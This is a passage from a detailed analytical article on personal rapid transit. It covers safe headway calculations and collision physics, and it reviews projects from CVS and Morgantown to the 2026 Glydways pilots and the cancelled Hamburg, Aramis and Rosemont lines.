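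Anderson made a similar claim and put a number on it. He wrote that in a well-designed system, a sudden stop would require at least two simultaneous major failures plus a freak voltage pulse, and that such events would be millions of years apart on average. He does not specify whether this is for one cabin or for a whole system. If it is one million years per cabin, a fleet of 64,000 would have such an event about every 16 years, which may be acceptable. The figure comes from failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and multiply the probabilities. That method is standard and useful, but it covers only the failures on the list, and the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, whereas a lightning strike or a software fault can cause several at once.

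### What a collision would do

The gap also affects how hard a follower hits the leader when it cannot stop in time. The next table uses the same cabin, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The leader brakes at 10 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s².

| Headway | Clear gap | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 3.7 m | 7.0 m/s |
| 0.76 s | 7.2 m | 9.2 m/s |
| 1.1 s | 12 m | 6.1 m/s |
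| 1.4 s | 15.7 m | No collision |

Impacts are worst at medium distances and mildest when cabins are very close, because the leader then has little time to slow down before the follower hits it. Hinman and Pitts (1973), in *Practical Safety Considerations for Short Headway Automated Transit Systems*, concluded that very short headways might be safe if operators could avoid separations of about one stopping distance. They also found that better emergency brakes would reduce safe headways more than any other improvement. Medium separations are hard to avoid because the gaps change constantly as cabins leave and join the line at every station and junction.

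The pattern does not hold when the leader hits something immovable, such as a fallen tree. At a half-second headway, the follower reaches the stopped leader in 0.28 seconds, before its brakes have come on, and strikes it at the full 13.4 metres per second. Irving answered that separation does nothing for the people in the cabin that hits the tree, so designers must protect those passengers anyway, and the same equipment would protect everyone behind them. This is a strong argument for crash protection but a weaker one for short gaps, because a longer gap can still keep one crash from becoming several.

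The protection consisted of long compressible bumpers, a rigid cabin and air bags. Irving calculated that passengers could survive running into an immovable object at 50 miles an hour without serious injury. At that speed the deceleration peaks at 62 g, and he put the limit of safe tolerance with air bags at about 60 g for very short impacts. A public system would also carry small children and frail old people, whose limits may be lower. All these crash figures come from calculations.

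Irving's chapter on safety ends with the belief that injuries would be "several orders of magnitude" rarer than in cars. According to the same paragraph, a realistic quantitative assessment would be premature until engineers had a specific design to analyse. The belief may well have been right, but in 1978 it was unverified, and the capacity figures for Los Angeles depended on it.

### CVS and Cabinentaxi

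Japan's Computer-controlled Vehicle System (CVS) was one of the few projects to build full-size hardware for these headways. It grew out of an exhibit of small driverless cars at the 1970 world exposition in Osaka. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry then paid for a test track with 4.8 kilometres of guideway at Higashimurayama, near Tokyo. The developers wanted 100 vehicles, but inflation reduced the number to 60.

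According to the *Description of the Japanese Computer-controlled Vehicle System (CVS)*, which draws largely on OTA's 1975 research, the design headway was one second. At that headway, each lane would carry 3,600 cabins an hour, with 14,400 seats. With 1.5 riders per cabin, the lane would carry 5,400 people an hour.

The CVS cabins had an emergency brake, fired by an explosive charge, that clamped the guideway and slowed them at 2 g. The headway formula suggests a reason for braking this hard. For a cabin 3 metres long travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, a 2 g brake gives a brick-wall headway of 0.55 seconds plus the reaction time. CVS could therefore run cabins one second apart and still satisfy the brick-wall criterion if the system reacted within about 0.45 seconds. With a 0.5 g brake, the headway for the same cabin would be at least 1.1 seconds at any speed, even with instant reactions.

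Meeting the rule required a brake that could injure passengers. They faced backwards in high-backed seats to soften the stop, but observers still worried about injuries. A false alarm would have needlessly exposed passengers to that risk.

By the middle of the 1970s, the engineers had consistently achieved headways of five seconds at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. They postponed shorter headways until they could test them without endangering the vehicles. A second phase began in the spring of 1976, and one of its aims was to run vehicles one second apart. Later accounts say the project achieved this, but the CVS description mentions only attempts. The second phase concentrated on cargo, and runs without passengers cannot show whether people would tolerate the emergency stops.

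In the usual account, Japan's transport ministry refused CVS a licence in 1978 because its headways and braking did not meet existing rail safety rules. Anderson's history of PRT gives a different explanation. Besides the bulky guideway, he blames stations with a single berth, which would have limited capacity, and vehicles without springs, which gave a rough ride. (The CVS description puts the guideway at two metres wide, a metre narrower than Anderson's figure.)

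Both explanations could be true, since the system may have failed both because it needed special permission and because it had few enthusiastic buyers. The refusal doesn't show whether the system was safe, although people often cite it as proof that regulators killed a safe system or stopped a dangerous one. A system can fail a rule written for railways without anyone having measured how dangerous it is.

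In Germany, the engineering firms Demag and MBB built Cabinentaxi and tested it at Hagen until the late 1970s. Accounts of the project report headways of 0.5 seconds on the test track. The long endurance tests used longer headways, which came down from just under three seconds to 1.9. These figures can all be right if the half-second runs were short demonstrations. The final track was 1.9 kilometres long and had 24 vehicles. At 10 metres per second and half a second apart, they would have filled only 120 metres of it.

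Cabinentaxi's designers did not insist on avoiding every collision. Irving reports that at a line speed of 10 metres per second they at first allowed a cabin to hit one that had stopped dead at up to 4 metres per second. They later considered allowing 8 metres per second for shorter headways. His formula for the clear gap S shows why:

S = Vτ + (V² − Vc²) / 2a

Here V is the line speed, τ the delay before braking takes effect and Vc the impact speed the designers permit. Allowing an impact at 4 metres per second shortens the braking distance by only 16 per cent, while allowing one at 8 metres per second shortens it by 64 per cent.

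A half-second headway at that speed puts the noses of the cabins 5 metres apart. Even if a cabin had no length and reacted instantly, it would have to brake at 8.4 m/s² to slow to 4 m/s before hitting a stopped cabin. Real cabins take up much of those 5 metres, which leaves less room to brake. Running half a second apart therefore meant either accepting harder impacts or assuming that the cabin ahead would never stop dead.

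The German tests are the best evidence that automatic controls could hold small cabins very close together. The cabins covered more than 400,000 vehicle-miles on the track between 1975 and 1978, which is also substantial evidence about reliability but much weaker evidence about rare sudden stops. The 1978 endurance test lasted 10,000 vehicle-hours, which the fleet proposed for Los Angeles would have accumulated in less than ten minutes.

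### What evidence a shorter gap needs

Critics of the brick-wall criterion were right that it poorly describes how small cabins fail. Drivers do not follow it. A car at 60 miles an hour, braking at 7 m/s² after a one-second reaction, would need a headway of about three seconds to satisfy it. Anderson notes that a busy freeway lane carries 1,800 to 2,000 vehicles an hour, or about one every two seconds. Planners who held PRT to the criterion required more of it than of the roads it was supposed to replace. In some ways the cabins would also have been safer in a crash than cars, since they were all about the same weight, kept to a fixed track and had no standing passengers.

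The comparison with driving supports short PRT headways less than it seems to. Motorists accept occasional pile-ups partly because they control their own cars. PRT passengers could not choose a safer distance, and a public authority that chose a half-second headway would be responsible for every collision it caused.

The brick-wall criterion also doesn't require anyone to know how hard the leader might stop, a practical advantage that its critics tended to overlook. An inspector can measure the follower's brakes and reaction time on a test track in a few weeks, including on wet rails and with a full load. Without the criterion, the developer has to establish a limit for b that holds for every possible failure, such as a broken axle, a part that drops and jams, or a cabin that strikes the divider at a junction. These events are rare, so a short track with a few dozen vehicles will probably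 not produce them. The developer has to rely on crash tests, failure analysis, and whatever evidence the first lines in service can add.

*Analysis of Minimum Safe Headway for No Collisions* proposes that planners choose headway criteria based on what the control system can do and "sufficient failure experience". It also requires planners to account for differences in braking between vehicles. OTA had identified the same problem, since the emergency brakes of the time applied a fixed force, so a full cabin slowed less than an empty one. OTA wanted brakes that gave the same deceleration whatever the load, wind or slope.

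"Sufficient failure experience" creates a circular problem if a system must have short headways before it can open. The problem is much easier to solve if a line can open with long headways and shorten them as evidence comes in, which is roughly what British inspectors later had in mind for ULTra. A small line can do this because it needs little capacity, but a network can't if its budget depends on carrying 10,000 people an hour from the first year.

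The US rule eventually changed. On 5 May 2021, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) published *Automated People Mover Standards* (2021), which replaced the 2013 edition. Some accounts attribute the revision to the mechanical engineers' society, but ASCE publishes the standard. Dubey (2021), in *Updated ASCE Standard 21 Establishes Acceptable Level of Safety and Performance*, announced that the new edition contained new mandatory requirements on "separation assurance" for automated transit networks, the newer name for PRT.

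A committee considering the change in 2018 proposed replacing the brick-wall separation with one based on the shortest distance in which the leader could stop and the longest distance the follower might need. By published accounts, the 2021 edition adopted this approach, which amounts to using the full headway formula with the largest realistic value of b and the smallest realistic value of a.

The new approach helps PRT, but less than its advocates had hoped. If worn tyres or a heavy load reduce the follower's braking in the earlier example from 5 to 4 m/s², while the leader can still brake at 10, the minimum headway is 1.7 seconds and the line carries at most 3,100 people an hour. Under the brick-wall criterion, the same cabin would need 2.4 seconds and the line would carry 2,250. To run cabins half a second apart, a supplier would still have to show that they react in under 0.3 seconds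 and that none can ever brake harder than the one behind it.

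## What the working lines proved and what they left untested

No public line has ever had to run cabins half a second apart. Morgantown, the oldest, keeps its vehicles at least 15 seconds apart, and the newer lines have too few cabins to fill a guideway. Their years of service are still evidence, but what that evidence supports depends on whether a component, a single line or a whole network was in operation.

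Component evidence comes from testing one part, such as a brake on a wet track. Line evidence comes from a complete system that carries passengers between a few stations, with real weather, staff and riders. It can reveal failures that tests of single parts cannot, such as a jammed door that holds up every vehicle behind it. Network evidence would have to come from many lines that join and cross, with enough cabins for trouble at one junction to reach the next. Failures that can't occur on a single line could then appear, as when two streams of cabins reach a junction and neither has room for the other.

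### Morgantown

In August 1970 West Virginia University proposed an automatic line between its campuses, with 3.6 miles of double guideway, six stations and 90 vehicles. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration (UMTA), the federal transit agency, took over the project as a national demonstration.

The deadline was political. Anderson writes that developers were promising an urban demonstration in about two years, so the transport secretary, John Volpe, wanted President Nixon to be able to ride the system before the election of November 1972. UMTA hired NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as system manager. The laboratory asked for money to analyse the whole system first, as it did for spacecraft, but UMTA allowed neither the time nor the budget. The laboratory resigned in August 1971, saying its engineers could not "maintain their reputation for technical excellence" in such a programme.

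Volpe dedicated a prototype in October 1972, in time for the election, but most of the testing came afterwards. According to Henderson and colleagues, engineers ran five vehicles over the next few months and found they had to redesign a good deal. In May 1975, full operational tests with many vehicles were still to come. The 1972 prototype was closer to a test of components than to a working line.

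Early estimates put the cost at $15 million to $20 million. By June 1975 UMTA had spent $64.2 million on half the planned system: three stations, 45 vehicles and 2.2 miles of double guideway. The planners had also dropped a three-way interchange, the part of the layout most like a network.

Morgantown's original line cost about $29 million a mile. Henderson and colleagues put the cost of a rail line at $20 million to $50 million a mile for about 30,000 passengers an hour in each direction, whereas Morgantown could carry 5,040 in theory. Part of Morgantown's cost was for development that a second city would not have had to repeat. But the 1978–79 extension cost another $64 million for about 1.4 miles, two new stations and about two dozen vehicles, so the price per mile did not fall, even after adjusting for inflation.

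The line then carried passengers for five decades. *Personal Rapid Transport at Vectus, Ltd* (Edelman, 2010), a business case study, reports more than 63 million passengers up to 2009. In the 2006 fiscal year the system broke down 259 times and lost about 66 of its 3,640 scheduled hours, so it was available 98 per cent of the time, compared with the 96 per cent required by the 1975 specification. By 2015 availability had fallen to 90 per cent as the equipment aged and spare parts became scarce. A student making ten trips a week would have run into a stoppage about every five weeks in 2006 and about every week in 2015.

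The first injuries in published accounts occurred on 30 November 2016, when two vehicles collided between stations and two of the six people on board needed treatment for minor injuries. On 10 February 2020 a boulder rolled off the hillside and struck a vehicle, and one of the two students inside suffered several pelvic fractures.

If nobody was hurt in the first 63 million trips, the true injury rate in those years was very probably below one in 20 million trips. Few new transport systems have a better record, but these vehicles ran at least 15 seconds apart. At 30 miles an hour that is 200 metres, more than five times the distance a vehicle needs to stop gently enough for standing passengers. The record is therefore very little evidence of how safe cabins would be with less than four metres between them. The long gap also did not prevent the 2016 collision.

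The risk of an accident like the boulder grows with the length of the guideway. Morgantown has had one such accident in roughly 160 mile-years (3.6 miles for about 45 years). At that rate, the 728 kilometres proposed for Gothenburg would have two or three a year. One accident on a steep hillside is not enough to estimate the rate for a Swedish city, but the hazard took 45 years to appear on a short line, and no test of brakes or controls would have revealed it.

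### AIRTRANS at Dallas/Fort Worth

AIRTRANS came closer to a network than any other early project. It began service when the new Dallas/Fort Worth airport opened in January 1974, with 13 miles of one-way guideway, 74 switches, 55 station stops and 68 vehicles on 17 overlapping loops. The builder, LTV Aerospace, committed to moving passengers, airport staff, baggage, mail, supplies and rubbish on the same guideways.

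Only the five passenger loops stayed in regular use through the first year. The system could no longer transfer baggage and mail fast enough because the airlines had shortened their connection times after LTV designed it. Trucks did much of the other work, and the airport kept buses on standby for any stoppage longer than about 15 minutes. LTV reported that its costs had exceeded the $35.3 million contract by more than $18 million. Henderson and colleagues had no total for operating costs, but they saw signs that the cost of running the system and the standby services seriously concerned the airlines and the airport board.

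The safety record was good, with more than three million vehicle-miles in the first year and no serious injury. Reliability also improved, and by the second year the airport seldom needed the buses.

Much of the early trouble came from the layout. The loops shared one-way track with few places to pass, so one stalled vehicle or failed trackside part could stop the whole system. Vehicles could not push each other, so if a repair crew could not restart one, a tow vehicle had to go onto the guideway and pull it out. A single loop with the same vehicles would have had the same breakdowns, but each would have stopped only that loop.

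In March 1975 a dispute between the airlines, the airport board and LTV closed the entire system for eleven days, although nothing had broken. All the vehicles stopped because they depended on the same contract.

AIRTRANS left the hardest parts of PRT untested. Its vehicles followed fixed loops, so the control system never had to find a route for each party of passengers or send an empty vehicle to someone who had just pressed a button.

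### Heathrow, Suncheon and the limits of a small fleet

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automated Guideway Transit* (1975) noted that every American shuttle and loop system was at an airport, a recreation centre or a private commercial site. At such sites, unlike on city streets, a single owner controls the land and many passengers have no convenient alternative.

Heathrow's owner, BAA, wanted pods only to replace a shuttle bus that ran every eight to ten minutes between Terminal 5 and a business car park. Edelman, writing before the opening, reports claims of a 70 per cent cut in energy use compared with the buses and a construction cost of $30 million. The developer expected a larger system to cost $1.17 a trip to run, 40 per cent less than the buses.

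Construction directly tested whether guideway could be built without disruption. Crews installed up to five 18-metre sections in a night, and BAA's project manager said the work had not disrupted the airport. This is useful evidence for a city, although BAA did not have to persuade residents to accept a guideway outside their windows. Public service was due in spring 2010 but began in 2011.

Traffic on the Heathrow line is light by the standards of a network. The car park has 1,500 spaces. Even if every car left each day and another took its place, only about one party a minute would travel in each direction. The size of the fleet also limits how busy the guideway can be. If every vehicle circulates all the time,

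average headway = round-trip time / number of vehicles

The next table applies this to three lines, allowing two minutes for stops in each round trip.

| Line | Round trip | Vehicles | Average headway with the whole fleet running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgantown | 25 min | 67 | 22 s |
| Suncheon | 13.5 min | 40 | 20 s |
| Heathrow | 12 min | 21 | 34 s |

These are rough figures, and the one for Suncheon assumes a constant 30 miles an hour. A few vehicles can still run close together, but a fleet this small cannot keep a guideway full at short headways for an hour. The half-second networks would have sent 40 to 70 times as many cabins past each point as these averages imply.

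Suncheon's supplier, Vectus, had already tested more than the Korean line uses. On its track at Uppsala, three vehicles merged and diverged under computer control, and the Swedish rail agency approved the track as safe in 2007. The vehicles could also clear snow and ice from the rails. But at Suncheon, passengers board on the main line at two stations. If each cabin occupies a boarding place for 30 seconds, only 120 an hour can use that place, however well the controls work. Several places in a row raise the number, but every cabin still has to stop. The line has shown that Vectus vehicles can serve visitors to a park, but it has made little use of the merging tested at Uppsala.

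Masdar is an even smaller test, with two passenger stations out of the 83 in the master plan. With two stations, a cabin that drops someone off is either where the next passenger will board or at the other end of the only route.

### What changes as the fleet grows

One stalled vehicle does little harm if others can get past it. The Tampa airport shuttles ran in pairs on parallel tracks, so if one stopped, passengers could take the other, and if both stopped, they could walk to the terminal in less than four minutes. Engineers call it graceful failure when service gets worse without collapsing. Henderson and colleagues warned that Morgantown would "not fail gracefully". Its vehicles could not push one another, it had few sidings and no crossovers, and clearing a stalled vehicle would take about half an hour.

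Even at Tampa, the backup was weaker than it looked. Each car stopped unexpectedly about once in 20 hours and was back in service in less than seven minutes on average. If the two cars on a route failed independently, both would be stopped at once about every ten weeks, but Henderson and colleagues report that it happened about once a week. Sometimes one car may have been out for maintenance when the other stopped. The rest would be correlated failures, in which units fail together from a shared cause, such as a power cut. A plainer example came in February 2006, when a garage fire destroyed one of the driverless shuttles at Rivium and badly damaged another.

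Morgantown's record allows a rough estimate of breakdowns in larger fleets. Vehicle faults caused 159 of the 259 stoppages in 2006. The system had about 70 vehicles and operated for 3,640 hours that year, so vehicles averaged at most 1,600 hours of running between these faults. The true figure is lower because the whole fleet did not run all the time. The average stoppage lasted 15 minutes. The table applies these figures to three of the proposed networks.

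| Fleet | Vehicle breakdowns | Average number of stalled vehicles at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Morgantown, about 70 | One every 23 hours | 0.01 |
| Sigtuna plan, 600 | One every 2 hours 40 minutes | 0.1 |
| Gothenburg plan, up to 17,000 | 11 an hour | 2.7 |
| Los Angeles plan, 64,000 | 40 an hour | 10 |

New cabins should break down less often than vehicles designed in the early 1970s. But for a Los Angeles network to have breakdowns as rarely as Morgantown's, each cabin would have to run for about 170 years between faults. No manufacturer could promise that, so a large network must be able to keep running with several cabins stalled.

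A citywide network would also have to clear faults quickly. If a cabin passes every second, 900 arrive behind a stalled one in 15 minutes. At four metres each, they would form a queue 3.6 kilometres long. On a grid with lines half a mile apart, that queue would run through four junctions and stop traffic on the crossing lines too. Clearing the fault in one minute would limit the queue to 240 metres. Computers could also reroute cabins if the other guideways had room. On Morgantown's line, where vehicles run at least 15 seconds apart, at most 60 could arrive in 15 minutes.

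Merging gets harder as traffic increases, even when nothing breaks. Each guideway can be treated as a row of moving slots. If two guideways meet at a junction and a tenth of the slots on each are occupied, a cabin on one has a one-in-ten chance of finding another cabin alongside it, and one of them must then slow down or speed up. Over a trip with ten such junctions, the cabin has a 35 per cent chance of never finding another alongside it. If the guideways are 45 per cent full, that chance falls to about one in 400. Nearly every trip then depends on repeated adjustments, each of which can force the cabin behind to adjust as well.

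Henderson and colleagues identified managing empty vehicles, along with short headways, as the most severe technical challenge for PRT. If 1,000 cabins an hour carry people into a city centre in the morning and only 100 carry people out, another 900 must return empty, making up 45 per cent of all cabin movements. Anderson's allowance of one empty cabin in three is right when the main flow is three times the return flow. In a real city, flows would also differ between stations and shift through the day, so the control system would have to send cabins to stations before anyone there requested them.

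Morgantown largely avoids this problem. Because classes end at known times, its operators run vehicles on fixed routes during predictable busy periods instead of waiting for requests. When the system does respond to requests, a vehicle typically leaves once 15 people are waiting for the same destination or the first has waited five minutes. This is sensible for a university, but it means that half a century of service has produced little evidence about supplying private cabins on demand.

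A working line can measure the breakdown rates, boarding times and repair times that anyone simulating a larger network has to assume. The most valuable data from the small lines may be the routine figures in their maintenance logs.

### Glydways in Dubai and Atlanta

The newest public trial began in October 2026 on Bluewaters Island in Dubai. Its electric vehicles, from Glydways, the Californian company behind the Florida proposal, steer themselves along narrow reserved tracks. The National's *Driverless Glydways electric pods launched on Dubai's Bluewaters Island* (2026) gives a capacity of four to six people per vehicle and a top speed of 50 kilometres an hour.

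Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority planned to use a four-week trial to assess safety, the reliability of the controls and the experience of passengers, according to The Village Україна's *У Дубаї почали тестувати безпілотний громадський транспорт на відокремлених трасах* (2026). The article gives the sensors, speed and battery range, but not the fleet size or headway.

The larger figures predate the trial. In February, Dubai Media Office's *RTA signs agreement with Glydways to launch first automated transit network programme* announced a capacity of more than 20,000 passengers an hour in both directions combined. Groups of more than ten vehicles would travel under electronic control, with a one-second headway.

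A one-second headway allows 3,600 vehicles an hour in each direction. To move 10,000 people an hour, each vehicle would need to carry 2.8 on average, even with no empty vehicles and no gaps. Anderson's allowances double the average headway and leave a third of the vehicles empty, which reduces the flow to 1,200 occupied vehicles an hour. Each would then need to carry 8.3 passengers, but the vehicles hold six at most. Running vehicles in tight groups may waste fewer slots than Anderson assumed, but moving 10,000 people an hour would still let few of them travel privately in parties of one or two.

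The headway also depends on the safety argument. At 50 kilometres an hour, the fronts of vehicles one second apart are 14 metres apart. If each vehicle is 3 metres long, a follower that reacted instantly would still have to brake at about 0.9 g to avoid hitting a leader that stopped instantly. A service with one-second headways therefore almost certainly relies on the leader never stopping that abruptly.

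The same announcement described the system as "achieving safety and availability standards comparable to mass transit systems". Glydways had no public line at the time, so this safety claim was unverified, though it may turn out to be true. Four weeks of service can reveal a common fault, such as doors that jam every day, but is far too short to measure rare injuries. Service in October and November also doesn't expose the vehicles to the worst of Dubai's summer heat.

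In *Dubai to launch Glydways network of autonomous vehicles this year* (Husain, 2026), Glydways' chief executive, Mark Seeger, expected the first phase to begin within four months of February, but it began after eight months.

Glydways' American pilot will run half a mile between an airport train station and an arena south of Atlanta. Passenger Transport's *Atlanta to Pilot Autonomous Electric Vehicle Transit Network* (2026) reported that construction started in February and that free rides were due in December. The pilot grew out of a 2019 feasibility study that, according to an earlier Glydways timeline, identified PRT as the ideal solution. That timeline had construction starting in 2025 and described a two-year pilot. The current timeline, in Glydways' *South Metro Atlanta*, lists a possible expansion from 2027, which could begin before the trial meant to justify it has ended.

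Gadget Review's *Atlanta's Robot Transit System Could All But Eliminate Traffic* puts the planned fleet at five vehicles. If they shuttled along a half-mile route at top speed without stopping, one would pass any point in one direction every 23 seconds on average. With two minutes of stops in each round trip, the average would be about 48 seconds. Glydways could still run all five together, one second apart, which would be useful evidence that the controls can hold a short gap. But it would not show that vehicles can join a stream in which another arrives every second.

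If the Atlanta vehicles ran constantly for 12 hours a day with two people in each, they would carry about 3,600 people a day, or 2.6 million over two years. If nobody were hurt, the pilot could rule out an injury rate above roughly one in 900,000 trips. That result would be respectable but about twenty times weaker than the one from Morgantown's first decades, and real ridership will probably be lower.

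New Atlas' *Atlanta to host first fully automated on-demand public transit system* calls autonomous vehicles on reserved lanes "fairly straightforward engineering" and describes the economics at scale as the real test. The engineering probably is straightforward on a half-mile line with three stops, but the company advertises 10,000 people an hour on a guideway two metres wide. At that volume, the cost per passenger depends on the engineering, because longer headways would spread the cost of each mile of track over fewer passengers.

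Atlanta's transit authority is to lead a study of whether the system should expand. The authority can learn from a half-mile pilot how many hours the vehicles run between breakdowns and how many minutes it takes to clear one. No feasibility study has had these figures for these vehicles. The authority could use them to estimate how often a fleet of 500 would block its own track.

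## Why projects stopped before becoming networks

Most earlier PRT projects ended before a public line could produce figures of that kind. People who worked on them and people who opposed them have blamed the cost and appearance of guideways, technical failure, safety rules, the lack of a buyer willing to go first, lobbying by the conventional transit industry, and weak demand. Six projects left enough of a record to test these explanations: a US federal programme that ended in 1974, Cabinentaxi in Hamburg, Aramis in Paris, Raytheon's line at Rosemont near Chicago, and the planned expansions at Masdar City and Heathrow.

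### The American programme of 1973

The fullest account of the federal programme comes from Anderson, who had a stake in it because, he says, his group at the University of Minnesota was going to take part. In his telling, the White House took up PRT first. President Nixon announced a development programme in January 1972, and UMTA, the federal transit agency, was told to put $20 million into it but ignored the instruction. By the autumn, transport officials had agreed to work with NASA on a plan, but it stalled when Nixon replaced his appointees after the November election.

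In March 1973 UMTA's new administrator, Frank Herringer, announced a programme to develop high-capacity PRT with headways of half a second to one second. He told Congress that such a system could carry as many passengers as rapid rail for about a quarter of the capital cost. By August 1974 his staff had a request for proposals and a press release ready, but then a new head of research, George Pastor, moved the money into a less ambitious programme. Anderson blames heavy lobbying by the rail industry and by makers of other automated systems who feared they would never recover their investments.

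Charles Broxmeyer, a manager in UMTA's research office, showed Anderson the unused press release that autumn and was furious about the cancellation. This is good evidence that the programme was ready and that UMTA dropped it, but weaker evidence about why. The motive is plausible, since manufacturers had by then spent about $100 million of their own money on automated systems. UMTA's budget also mattered far more to conventional transit than to its rivals. According to another chapter of OTA's 1975 study, *Assessment of AGT Research and Development*, only $23.4 million of the agency's $984.6 million in fiscal 1974 went to new systems and automation, and the estimate for fiscal 1975 was $7.9 million.

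But an official could have dropped the programme without any lobbying. The same chapter estimated that getting PRT into cities would take 10 to 15 years and about $250 million. In 1968, HUD had given the same figure for a prototype in less than ten years. Inflation had reduced the sum's real value, but after seven years and $95 million of federal spending on automated guideways, the expected wait was longer. In 1975, OTA itself advised against building PRT hardware.

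Anderson's account also suggests another explanation, turnover among officials, which he develops less. Three times between 1969 and 1974, a change of officials undid what their predecessors had agreed or planned: HUD's successors set aside its studies, Nixon's reshuffle stalled the NASA plan, and Pastor redirected Herringer's money. In Britain, too, a new minister refused in 1972 to extend the government's Cabtrack project, which had reached a one-fifth scale model. He had reportedly read about it in the newspapers before anyone briefed him. A programme that needs ten years of steady funding is unlikely to survive such changes, even without opponents.

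### The funding trap

*Major Problems in Automated Guideway Transit* describes a circular funding problem that PRT would have faced even if the programme had gone ahead. American cities applied to UMTA for capital grants to build new transit lines, but UMTA's staff held that these grants were only for proven hardware, or for complete systems ready to carry paying passengers. A new system could be proven only by running it in a city, and cities would not build one without a grant.

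The research budget could have helped move systems from test tracks to public lines, but UMTA had no plan for doing so. It was also reluctant to write the standards that a new system would have to meet, so manufacturers could not find out how much evidence would be enough. A new federal rule required cities to compare their options, and the one-off costs of a first installation put a new system at a disadvantage.

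Morgantown's overruns had just shown UMTA the risk of buying an unproven system in a hurry, and OTA called its grants office "understandably" reluctant. The office made only two exceptions to the practice, for AIRTRANS at Dallas/Fort Worth airport and for a proposed line in Pittsburgh, and neither had put an automated line into a city.

Manufacturers had reasons to hold back too. Under a federal research contract, the government normally took the rights to any invention, could ask a company to bear up to half the cost, and could claim up to five per cent of later sales. In 1972 UMTA paid four companies up to $1.5 million each to show working automated systems at Transpo 72, an exhibition near Washington. Each reportedly overspent by $1 million to more than $2 million. The exhibits were meant to persuade city leaders to order a system. Anderson recalls that many cities offered to be sites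 if Washington paid the whole bill, but none was ready to put in its own money.

OTA outlined a solution. For GRT, it suggested a test track, then a line with 100 vehicles and 10 to 15 miles of guideway in a willing city. The city would run the line for three years and keep detailed records of safety, reliability, cost and public opinion. Only then would other cities apply for grants to buy the same system. This would take eight to ten years and cost about $150 million. PRT would follow a similar path, with checkpoints at which the government could stop if costs rose too much or the benefits disappeared.

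Removing part of the trap did not produce buyers. In the late 1970s UMTA chose several cities as sites for simple automated lines downtown and agreed to pay 80 per cent of the cost. OTA's *Impact of Advanced Group Rapid Transit Technology* (1980) records that Denver, Cleveland, Houston and St Paul had all reportedly withdrawn. Operators in the cities that OTA's staff visited mostly wanted more buses to relieve crowding. The withdrawals are limited evidence about demand for PRT, because the planned lines were short shuttles and loops that offered passengers much less than a PRT network would. But they do show that a city could turn down a new system even when most of the cost was covered, because it would still have to run the system afterwards.

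### Hamburg and Paris

West Germany did not have this problem. The federal government paid 80 per cent of Cabinentaxi's initial development and the manufacturers paid the rest. The city and the transport ministry joined in at the demonstration stage. The test track at Hagen had already produced years of results. Schneider (1992), in *A PRT Deployment Strategy to Support Regional Land Use*, judged that the German tests had proved PRT technically feasible, but that only a public line could show whether people would accept it.

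Hamburg planned to build that line. In January 1980 OTA expected it to carry passengers by 1981, about nine years ahead of any American equivalent, and thought its success would show that technological leadership had moved abroad. According to Anderson, an economic crisis that year forced drastic cuts, and the West German federal government withdrew its support. Anderson had represented the German manufacturers in the United States, so he was not a neutral observer here either. Neither his account nor OTA's suggests that the system had failed a test or that an inspector had objected to it.

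Even a finished Hamburg line would have left much of PRT untested. Its planned cabins held 12 people, so under OTA's 1975 definitions it would have been group rapid transit (GRT).

Aramis, developed by the French aerospace firm Matra, lasted longer. It began around 1970 with four-person cabins designed to travel in platoons, about 30 centimetres apart, using ultrasonic and optical sensors instead of couplings. A cabin could leave the platoon at its station, and cabins leaving a station would catch up with the platoon ahead. The small gaps made some sense for safety, since collisions are mildest between cabins that run very close together. Matra ran full-size vehicles at Orly airport from 1973 and later tested platooning at a site in southern Paris. The sponsors ended the project in 1987, after it had cost about 500 million francs, roughly $80 million at the time.

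By then the cabins held ten. Anderson calls the change a serious mistake, because strangers would have to share a small closed cabin and stations would become very hard to operate. He also suggests that wheel brakes may have made the spacing hard to control in wet weather.

The sociologist Bruno Latour's *Aramis, or the Love of Technology* (published in English in 1996) is written as a detective story in which a professor and a young engineer ask who killed the project. The engineers, officials and politicians they interview give conflicting answers: the technology was unfinished, the line would never pay, the politicians lost interest. Latour concludes that nobody killed Aramis, but that the participants, in his phrase, did not love it enough. They held on to the original idea of small cabins without couplings for some seventeen years while sites, governments and budgets changed, and they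 did too little to renegotiate the design in response.

This explains well how a project can run for so long when few of its sponsors are convinced, but it is hard to test because almost any cancelled project looks in hindsight as if its backers cared too little. Matra did make a considerable change by enlarging the cabin, and the Chicago project, described below, changed its design far more without finding a buyer.

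### Rosemont

In the 1990s the Regional Transportation Authority (RTA) for the Chicago area tried to build PRT with its own money. Raytheon, a large defence company, would develop the system. The village of Rosemont, beside O'Hare airport, would get a 3.5-mile line with seven or eight stations, linking a metro station with a convention centre, a theatre and offices.

For *Raytheon PRT Prospects Dim but not Doomed*, Samuel (1999) interviewed Raytheon's project manager, Steve Gluck, and Rosemont's chief engineer, Chris Burke, as the project was collapsing. The RTA had put in $21 million and Raytheon $45 million. Raytheon had built three full-size cars and a 600-metre test track with one station on a side track. The cars merged under computer control, ran five seconds apart, and in August 1998 operated 16 hours a day for five days. Everyone involved seemed to agree that the cars performed as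 promised.

The cars fell short of the 2.5-second headway Raytheon had designed for, but Rosemont did not need it. The forecast was two million rides a year, or about 5,500 a day. If a tenth of those fell in the busiest hour, with 1.5 people in each car, the whole line would need fewer than 400 loaded cars an hour, and a five-second headway lets 720 pass a single point. Critics have since called the system a technical failure. Light Rail Now's *Personal Rapid Transit* (2004), an attack on PRT by advocates of light rail, quotes an engineering magazine's verdict that it "proved to be unworkable", but the interviews from 1999 are better evidence.

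The main problem was the price. According to Chicago magazine, the line was originally meant to cost $10 million to $15 million a mile. The later estimate was $124 million in total, or $35 million a mile. Gluck told Samuel the figure had risen to over $40 million a mile, and Light Rail Now cites $50 million. At a dollar a ride, the line would take in $2 million a year. Borrowing $124 million at five per cent over 30 years would cost about $8 million a year, or $4 a ride, before operating costs. At the original price, the same loan would have cost between $1.10 and $1.70 a ride. Fares would not have paid for the line even then, but the increase made the subsidy it needed much larger.

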